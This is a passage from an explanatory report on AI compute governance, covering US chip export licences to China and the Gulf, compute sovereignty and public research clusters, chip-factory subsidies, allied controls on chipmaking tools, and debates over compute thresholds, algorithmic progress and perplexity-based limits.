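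The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) still commits the government to promoting American technology worldwide. It also describes the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual way for an agency to describe its own regulation.

### From the H20 to the H200

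Policy on sales to China changed faster. The administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, and in July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant licences after all. In August, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the H20 and a similar AMD chip. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging for licence applications. The payments also did nothing for security, since they don't make a chip any less useful to China's armed forces.

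The H20 fitted Sacks's argument fairly well because it was good enough to keep Chinese customers but much slower than the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 had hidden security flaws, which Nvidia denied. The regulators also discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

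In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which was deliberately weakened for sale to China, and American companies had been using the H200 to train their own models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is just under the first limit. Blackwell chips still face a presumption of denial.

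An applicant must certify several things:

- Americans can get enough of the chip, and the exports won't delay their orders or take foundry capacity from equally or more advanced chips for them.
- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- The buyer will check its own customers and stop prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely.
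- An independent laboratory based in the United States will test a sample of the chips before export.

The applicant must also name any remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America first. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that they then face a 25% import tariff, which President Trump introduced on the same day. The tariff gives the government its share without directly taxing exports.

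Officials can check some of these conditions. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and Nvidia's accounts show how many chips it has sold. The promise about foundry capacity is harder to believe for newly made H200s, because they need packaging and high-bandwidth memory that are scarce in 2026. The customer checks depend on the Chinese buyer, and Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services when asked.

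### How many chips China received

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published details of the licences, which the government normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals took six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

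The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes are linked to China's military. The listing doesn't by itself stop a company from buying American chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

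If all the approved chips were H200s, they would equal less than 4% of the AI compute added worldwide in a year, based on a worldwide total of about 40 million H100-equivalents and 2.6-fold annual growth. They would increase China's stock by about a fifth, assuming China has a tenth of the worldwide total. On these figures, the gain to China is a more serious objection to the sales than the shortage at home.

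China has received far fewer chips than BIS approved. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. Beijing allowed the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware). Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Many went to Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

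By early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Nvidia's accounts suggest a smaller trade. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips, while the estimated stockpile of 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales to China, or the estimate is too high. In mid-November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped these shipments and had no plans for more.

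Beijing's behaviour is the best evidence against the market case for selling chips to China. In July, The Information reported that officials would let Chinese companies import a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference. Beijing could therefore use American chips where its own were weakest and reserve the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. Sacks himself had said in December 2025 that China was turning down the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

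This aim is older than the American controls. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 *Made in China 2025* plan called for much greater self-sufficiency. The controls probably made officials more determined, and nobody can know how many American chips China would have bought without them. But it is hard to blame American policy for Huawei's protected market when the Chinese government is rejecting chips that American officials have approved.

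Huang's claims about what Chinese companies want are better supported. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's November report on the stockpile. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. Chinese developers clearly still prefer Nvidia's chips and software. But their government can overrule that preference, so selling more chips doesn't necessarily make China more dependent on them.

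### The exports programme and the Gulf

The market case is more convincing in countries that have no realistic chance of making their own AI chips. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would offer complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, AI models, security and applications in areas such as health care or farming. The government would help with diplomacy, loans and guarantees, the last two from bodies such as the Export-Import Bank. The programme was partly a response to Huawei, which had won mobile network customers in many countries by offering complete systems with cheap finance from Chinese state banks.

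The largest deals are in the Persian Gulf, where governments have plenty of money and energy. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. Nvidia also agreed to supply several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, starting with 18,000.

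The first approvals for the two Gulf companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. G42's allowance still came to about 1.3 billion TPP if the chips were B200s. That is 60% more than the Diffusion Rule's cap for the whole country, although the rule would have let an approved company exceed the cap.

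In return, the Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones, prevent chip diversion, and finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those they built at home. The Commerce Department also made its November approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, but didn't publish the details.

Critics worry that chips or access to them could reach China through the Gulf, and that American companies would come to rely on data centres in countries whose governments they can't control. Another concern is that selling chips abroad leaves fewer for American customers. A supply of 500,000 chips a year, if all were B200s, would equal about 5% of the compute the world added in the past year. But American customers might not have been able to use all of those chips at once, because many American data-centre projects are waiting for electricity.

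G42 also provides some of the best evidence that selling chips can bring influence. It used to have close ties with Chinese companies, including Huawei. Under American pressure, it began removing Chinese equipment in 2023 and then sold its investments in China. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 needed American chips, but Washington could set conditions on their sale because by then it required a licence to export them to the Emirates and could refuse to grant one.

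## The access case of allied governments and researchers

Like G42, many friendly governments depend on American suppliers for chips. They worry less about keeping chips from China than about having too little computing power of their own, or relying on foreign companies that could raise prices, change terms or cut off access. University researchers are in a similar position with the largest AI companies, even in the United States, where most of the world's AI chips are.

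### Where AI compute is and who owns it

Only about 18% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project on Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's share at roughly 5%, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025. Europe produces about a quarter of the world's economic output.

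Europe 2031 puts China's share of AI compute at about 11% when measured by the electricity the chips draw, but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. The 5% comes from Epoch AI's ownership data, which leaves out smuggled chips. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, as Epoch AI estimates, the true share is about 7.5%.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their data centres are abroad, and they rent many of their chips to others. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

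In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) used cloud companies' websites to map where customers could rent AI chips from nine providers with about 70% of the world market. They counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Of 225 regions, 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, and in nine of the countries the chips were suitable only for inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with such a region, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

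The EU had 27 AI regions and the United States 26, although the United States has many times as much AI compute. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that the count records which types of chip a region offers but not how many. It therefore shows where customers can rent AI chips, but not how much computing they can get.

### Territory, owners and chip suppliers

"Compute sovereignty" means a country's control over the computing power it relies on. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide it into three questions: how much AI compute is in the country, which country the data centres' owners come from, and which country the chip suppliers come from.

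A government can inspect data centres on its own territory and apply its laws to them. Nearby data centres also respond faster, which matters for some uses. But the country has to find the electricity, water and land for them. Countries without data centres rent capacity abroad, sometimes on poor terms. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* describes Kenyan start-ups whose staff work at night because foreign capacity is cheaper then.

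A data centre on a country's territory may still belong to a foreign company. American companies run 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, The Decoder reports. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share of investment was 56%. These figures are rough because the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power and couldn't identify an operator for 36% of it.

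The nationality of the operator matters because a government can give orders to its own companies wherever they work. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can make American companies hand over data they store abroad. Sanctions can have a similar reach. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not stopped its services to the court.

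Even a locally owned data centre usually runs on Nvidia chips, so a change in American export rules could stop it from expanding. Most allied countries can buy these chips without an American licence. But the Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped, would have capped sales to 17 EU members, so Europeans know their access isn't guaranteed. If control over computing power requires only local data centres with local owners, the United States, China and a handful of European countries have it, according to ITPro. No country comfortably qualifies if it must also make its own chips, since American designers depend on TSMC and Chinese chipmakers still rely on foreign machines.

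These kinds of dependence could cause harm at different speeds. A cloud company can lock out a customer in minutes. A country that can't buy new chips keeps the ones it has, but its share of the world's stock would fall to about a seventh of its original level in two years if that stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. A hospital with confidential records should therefore care most about who runs its data centre, while a government planning a national AI industry should care more about its future supply of chips.

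American companies now sell products meant to reassure foreign governments. Nvidia is working with Deutsche Telekom on a "sovereign" AI cloud in Germany, which gives customers a German operator but leaves them dependent on American chips. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that such products increase local control but often shift a country's dependence rather than end it.

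### Public computers for research

Several governments provide computing power to researchers and small companies that couldn't afford the market price.

| Programme | Chips | Public money | Users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Equal to about 5,000 H100s in early 2024, mostly in one computer that has since retired | $35 million over five years for an operations centre | More than 800 research projects | Pilot since January 2024, becoming permanent |
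| UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s in Bristol and 1,024 Intel GPUs in Cambridge at launch | About £350 million by 2030 for the first two sites | Researchers, small companies and public bodies, free of charge | Running since July 2025 |
| EU AI factories | About 24,000 GH200s in JUPITER, the largest system | About €500 million for JUPITER | Researchers and companies, especially start-ups | 19 sites chosen by October 2025; JUPITER opened that September |
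| EU AI gigafactories | About 100,000 at each site | €20 billion fund for up to five sites | Mainly developers of large models | Legal basis approved in January 2026 |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 by the end of 2025 | About $1.2 billion over five years, including other AI projects | Start-ups, researchers and public bodies | Running, with another 20,000 chips announced in February 2026 |

The American programme mainly connects researchers with computers that already exist. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* calculated that 87.5% of the initial capacity was in Summit, a supercomputer due to close in October 2024. Without Summit, the programme would have had the equivalent of only about 600 H100s, while Meta was planning to own more than 350,000 by the end of 2024. The researchers' combined time on the original computers, including Summit, came to 3.2 × 10^24 operations at peak speed. That is less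 than a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and many projects had to share it.

The programme has since grown to more than 25 private partners, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs it. Bruch (*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026) reports that the new operations centre will build a single website where researchers can apply for computing time, data and models. The $35 million grant doesn't pay for computers. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the whole resource. In August 2026 NSF announced another $100 million for regional AI centres, but the total is still far below that recommendation. MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill this year to establish NAIRR in law.

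Britain has bought its own machines, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which contains 5,448 GH200s, each combining an H100-type processor with an ordinary one. By the time it opened, Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle had about 55 times as much capacity. Running at 40% of peak speed with no other users, Isambard-AI would need about 29 weeks to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

The British government has pledged more than £1 billion to make the AIRR twenty times larger by 2030 (Salmon, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, 2026). Twenty times Isambard-AI is about 109,000 chips, slightly more than the largest AI site had in September 2024. The government has paid for another Cambridge computer, Zenith, and in July 2026 was looking for a site for a machine that would combine different types of chip (DSIT, *Expression of Interest*, 2026). A separate national supercomputer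 in Edinburgh should open in early 2028 (EPCC, 2026).

The EU's AI factories combine supercomputers with staff who help companies and researchers use them. The gigafactories are meant for training frontier models and rely on private investors for most of their funding. By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories, but expressing interest takes little commitment, and each site would need several billion euros and a large grid connection.

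India pays private data-centre companies to rent out their chips at a discount, for as little as 65 rupees (about $0.75) an hour. The government can therefore add newer chips without replacing a supercomputer it owns. But the scheme doesn't make India much more independent. *Sovereign AI* (2025) lists chip design and cloud infrastructure among the country's remaining dependencies, and says India has no coordinated way to manage updates to AI models after their release.

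### Paying for chip factories

Public computers give a country access to chips but don't protect it if chip production stops. So governments have also paid companies to build chip factories at home.

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants and a tax credit for 25% of the cost of a factory. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025. The largest grants went to Intel ($7.9 billion), TSMC ($6.6 billion), Micron ($6.2 billion) and Samsung ($4.7 billion). TSMC has made 4nm processors in Arizona since late 2024, and Intel began volume production of its most advanced chips there in 2025. Other projects are late, including Intel's Ohio factory, which was planned for 2025 but won't open until 2030 or 2031 under the schedule Intel announced in February 2025.

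President Trump prefers ownership and tariffs to grants. In August 2025 the government exchanged $8.9 billion in grants it had promised Intel for about 10% of the company. Under a January 2026 trade agreement, a Taiwanese company building a factory in the US can import chips equal to 2.5 times the factory's planned output during construction without paying the US chip tariff, and 1.5 times its output after it opens.

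It is hard to know how much these policies achieved. TSMC raised its planned American investment from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025, while the president was threatening tariffs, and has since raised it further. But demand for AI chips was growing quickly and most of TSMC's biggest customers are American, so it had commercial reasons to expand there too.

The EU Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030, with €43 billion in public and private investment. In 2025 the EU's auditors called this very unlikely and cited a Commission forecast of 11.7%. Intel cancelled a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, for which Germany had offered about €10 billion. TSMC and three European partners are building a plant in Dresden with €5 billion in German aid. It should start production by the end of 2027, but its chips are mainly for cars and industrial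 machines, and none will use a process more advanced than 12nm. In September 2025 all 27 EU governments called for a revised law, and the Commission put a "Chips Act 2.0" on its 2026 programme.

Japan has taken the biggest technical risk. Rapidus plans to mass-produce 2nm chips in Hokkaido from 2027, although Japan's most advanced factories were many generations behind when the company was founded in 2022. It licensed the technology from IBM and made its first working 2nm transistors in July 2025. It still has to make large numbers of chips with few defects and win customers away from TSMC, which will be harder. The government plans to provide about 2.9 trillion yen ($19 billion) by early 2028. By comparison, TSMC said in January 2026 that it would invest at least $52 billion that year. Japan also subsidised a TSMC factory in Kumamoto, which has made older types of chip since late 2024. The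 factory was a safer investment because TSMC already knew how to make those chips.

So far, TSMC's Arizona factories are the only new plants from these programmes that make large numbers of leading AI processors. Europe's plants could prevent another shortage of chips for cars, but they won't give European AI developers more compute.

### Allied controls on chipmaking tools

Allied governments have some power of their own because their companies make machines that nobody else can supply. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses the term "interdependence sovereignty" for a government's ability to control what crosses its borders. The Netherlands has a great deal of it because of ASML, though the country has few AI chips.

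In 2019, after pressure from Washington, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to export an EUV machine to China expire. In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the American controls on older tools. Japan introduced licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines in September. The United States then used its own rules to restrict two older ASML models. A year later the Dutch government took over the licensing of those models from the United States.

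Cooperation has a practical benefit for the allies. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan but not from South Korea or Taiwan.

Allied companies have a lot to lose from tighter controls. China provided 36% of ASML's sales in 2024 and about two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's in the year to March 2025. The MATCH Act would also restrict repairs to machines already in China. Washington, however, has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and takes a share of the revenue. To Dutch or Japanese officials, this can look like protecting American sales while sacrificing those of their own companies. The American reply is that an H200 wears out and needs replacing, whereas a lithography machine helps China make its own chips for many years. That is a sound reason to treat machines more strictly than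 chips, but it doesn't settle how the allies should share the cost.

South Korea also worries about its chipmakers' factories in China. Samsung and SK Hynix equipped their large memory-chip factories there partly with American tools, and until the end of 2025 they had standing American permission to bring in more. The United States replaced it with permission they must renew every year, so they can no longer plan investments there with much confidence.

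Taiwan mostly supports restrictions on China and added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list in June 2025. But it disagrees with Washington about where factories should be, and in October 2025 it rejected an American proposal to make half of the chips the United States needs there. Many Taiwanese believe other countries will help defend the island partly because they need its chips, and they want production of the newest chips to stay in Taiwan.

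China can also punish countries for cooperating with the United States. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, because it feared that technology and production would move abroad. China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips, many of which the company packages in China. The chips are simple and cheap, but carmakers in several countries had to cut production or warned that they might. In November the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control of the company.

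The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains from minerals to AI data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea joined it in signing a non-binding declaration. The Netherlands, home of ASML, took part in the launch without signing, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, contributed only as a guest. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The Gulf states bring money and energy, and India brings engineers and a large market, but none of them makes advanced chipmaking tools. Pax Silica may help its members agree on investments in mines or factories, but it doesn't give them a joint export licensing system or guarantee them American chips.

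### How much compute is enough

Public clusters start small and quickly fall further behind. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the leading AI supercomputers have doubled in performance every nine months. At that rate their performance grows about a hundredfold in five years, so Britain's twentyfold expansion would leave the AIRR five times further behind. In the United States, the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* finds that the number of researchers who need computing and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

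Most research doesn't require as much computing power as the largest companies have. AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, which Isambard-AI could perform in about 13 hours. Its Cambridge partner, Dawn, has supported more than 350 projects, including work that could speed up the development of personalised cancer vaccines, according to Government Technology's *£36 million for Cambridge supercomputer*. Academics can also use such machines to test published models for safety problems that companies have little commercial reason to study. Public clusters widen access to AI research, but academics still can't use them to train a frontier model or repeat the largest companies' experiments.

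Complete self-sufficiency is a much less realistic aim. A country would need its own version of ASML, TSMC and the memory makers, as well as data centres and electricity. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* concludes that no country can claim complete self-sufficiency. *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026), from ICLE, an American law and economics centre that is wary of regulation, argues that a strict rule to buy only from local companies would mostly hurt Europeans. The largest AI companies have already reserved much of the best capacity for years to come, and smaller European buyers would have to accept slower research and more expensive services.

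This is a strong objection to banning foreign providers, but most supporters of compute sovereignty want less than a ban. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) distinguishes digital sovereignty from self-sufficiency and recommends public computing and reciprocal agreements between trusted partners. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries pool just enough compute to make their dependence reversible, so that a foreign supplier couldn't simply ignore their rules.

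Such a reserve could be fairly cheap if it only had to run existing models. The largest open models fit on about 16 H100s, so a computer the size of Isambard-AI could hold about 340 copies. Those copies might keep hospitals and essential public services running if a foreign company withdrew its models, but they couldn't serve a whole economy. The country would also have to test the replacement models and adapt its software before an emergency, and keep enough engineers to run the models.

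Europe's larger ambitions would make it compete with the United States for chips. Europe 2031 expects Europe to have slightly above 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031 on current policies and describes a plan to reach 15%. Because chip factories are already close to full capacity, new European data centres would mostly take chips from other buyers. Europe 2031 estimates that Europe would gain about nine percentage points of the world's compute from the United States and only about one and a half from China.

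## The sceptical case and how far computing power still matters

European plans to win a larger share of the world's chips assume that computing power will still determine what AI developers can do in 2031. Sceptics doubt both this assumption and compute governance more generally. They argue that the amount of compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, that any fixed limit soon goes out of date, and that control over chips gives too much power to whoever has it.

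Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made an influential case for the first two claims in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker called the thresholds shortsighted and expected them to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Developers could improve a model with little extra training compute by using better data, training it further on good examples, or having it work through a problem in steps. No released model had reached the American threshold of 10^26 operations, so lawmakers were guessing about models that didn't yet exist.

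Hooker pointed to small models that beat much larger ones. Falcon 180B, from the United Arab Emirates, took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train, by the rule of thumb given earlier. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released seven months after Falcon, took about a fifth as many. Llama scores 117 and Falcon 111 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests, although their margins of error overlap.

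Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 128. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released 14 months later, took about a tenth as many by Epoch AI's estimate and scores 145. Although the DeepSeek model scores higher, European law presumes only that the Llama model poses a systemic risk.

Both pairs compare models from different dates. When developers use the same methods and data, more compute still produces a better model, which is why they keep buying chips. Compute is therefore a fair guide to the general capability of models released around the same time, but a bad one for models released several years apart. It is a weaker guide to danger, because a specialised biological model can be risky even at a very small scale.

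Hooker suggested combining other measures of risk with a moving threshold, such as one that covers the top few per cent of models trained each year. A moving threshold wouldn't go out of date. But it would always cover some models, even in a year when every new model was harmless, and it would stop covering a dangerous model once enough larger ones existed.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach a given capability with less compute, so its pace affects how quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date. Published estimates of that pace range from threefold to 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things.

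The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted standard collections of text, then fitted a formula that separates the effect of better methods from that of more compute and data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold improvement each year. The uncertainty range of five to fourteen months corresponds to a yearly improvement of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold.

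Skill at predicting text is only part of what AI models need to write software and answer questions, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses tests of what models can do. Because most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, the paper places 179 models and 38 tests on one scale.

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

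The symbol σ stands for an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. GPT-4's capability is 1.60, GPT-4.5's is 2.09 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a test with a difficulty of 2.09 and a slope of 3 (an illustrative value), they would score about 19%, 50% and 84%. Because the tests overlap, the method can compare two models that never took the same test. Combined with estimates of training compute, the method puts algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year.

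The highest estimates, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, measure how quickly other developers catch up. For each level of capability, the method finds the least compute any model had needed to reach it by each date, and measures how fast that minimum falls. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented levels was close to 60-fold. The result is fragile because the rates for individual levels often rest on a handful of models and vary widely, from only twofold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another.

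The table applies each rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations today. At sixfold a year, an equivalent model two years later would need:

10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations

| What the estimate compares | Fall per year | Operations needed after two years | Time on 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11 months |
| Combined test scores | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 12 weeks |
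| Catching up, median | 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 | 11 days |
| Catching up, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 hours |

The same 1,000 chips would take eight years to complete the original run. The chips cost about $25 million, so even under the middle estimates, many companies and universities could train the model if they knew the improved methods.

Catching up is faster than improving the frontier for several reasons. A follower knows that the result is possible, and can train on the output of the model it is trying to match. Later models may also have been trained more on the kinds of question in the tests. Many of them reason at length before they answer, which shifts some of the computing from training to use. The text-prediction estimate leaves out nearly all of this, along with every improvement made after the main phase of training, so it is probably too low for a regulator's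 purposes. A rate of 60-fold is probably too high, because some of the improvement it measures comes from larger models.

Another complication is that some methods help more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company used the new methods with only 10^25 operations, the old ones would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, so the new methods would look only 2.5 times as efficient. The lower figure would be the relevant one under a cap on training compute.

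### Anthropic's figures and the laws set at 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the sceptics their best evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases considerably fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

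*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, describes the reasoning in detail. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capability. A developer working at full speed might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations.

Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Anthropic needs it to try out new methods, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. Its spending fits this description. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Heim and Koessler's optimistic 2024 estimate for a training run of 10^26 operations was $70 million, and at that price $10 billion would pay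 for about 140 such runs. Some of the spending goes on serving customers, but the training run that produces a finished model must still be a small part of the total.

The disclosure therefore weakens threshold laws more than it weakens export controls. A threshold applies to the computing power used to train one model, while export controls limit a country's whole stock of chips, including those used to discover better methods and those used to run finished models.

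Kaplan said "most", so Anthropic's largest models may still be above the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. One such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer with company-wide duties. But duties that apply to each frontier model could miss a very capable model just below the threshold. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 probably still covers many of these models.

机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. David Sacks, who has left the White House, objected that this would burden small developers and favour rich laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put the leading models at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. That is close to the public estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but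 far above what Anthropic disclosed for most of its models. A revenue test like those in California and New York would resolve most of the complaint about small developers.

A lower threshold would also go out of date. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, it cancels a tenfold reduction in the threshold in about 15 months. At a threefold rate this takes about two years, and at a 60-fold rate it takes less than seven months. A legislature that needs a year or more to amend a law can't keep up with the faster rates, so it would have to let a regulator adjust the threshold.

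Proposals for an international halt face a harder version of this problem, because they rely on inspectors finding every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. In a forum post, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called Anthropic's figures very bad news for such agreements, since clusters too small to monitor might become dangerous much sooner than the agreements' designers had assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied with a guess that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered since then are about three times as efficient. On those figures, a developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match it, or about six months on 16,000 H100s, and inspectors could find a cluster of that size. Nesov's numbers are guesses, but a frontier run can be smaller than outsiders believed and still be large. The important question is how much compute the dangerous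 abilities take.

### Measuring prediction instead of compute

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should instead compare models by how well they predict text they haven't seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The more probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, the lower its "loss". Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

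This measure reflects both better methods and more compute, so algorithmic progress doesn't make it obsolete as it does a compute threshold. Developers can also calculate it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki wants them to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring what their models do.

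The first limit could apply soon. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, finds that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months. That projection is based on less than a year of data and on a test made from OpenAI's own code.

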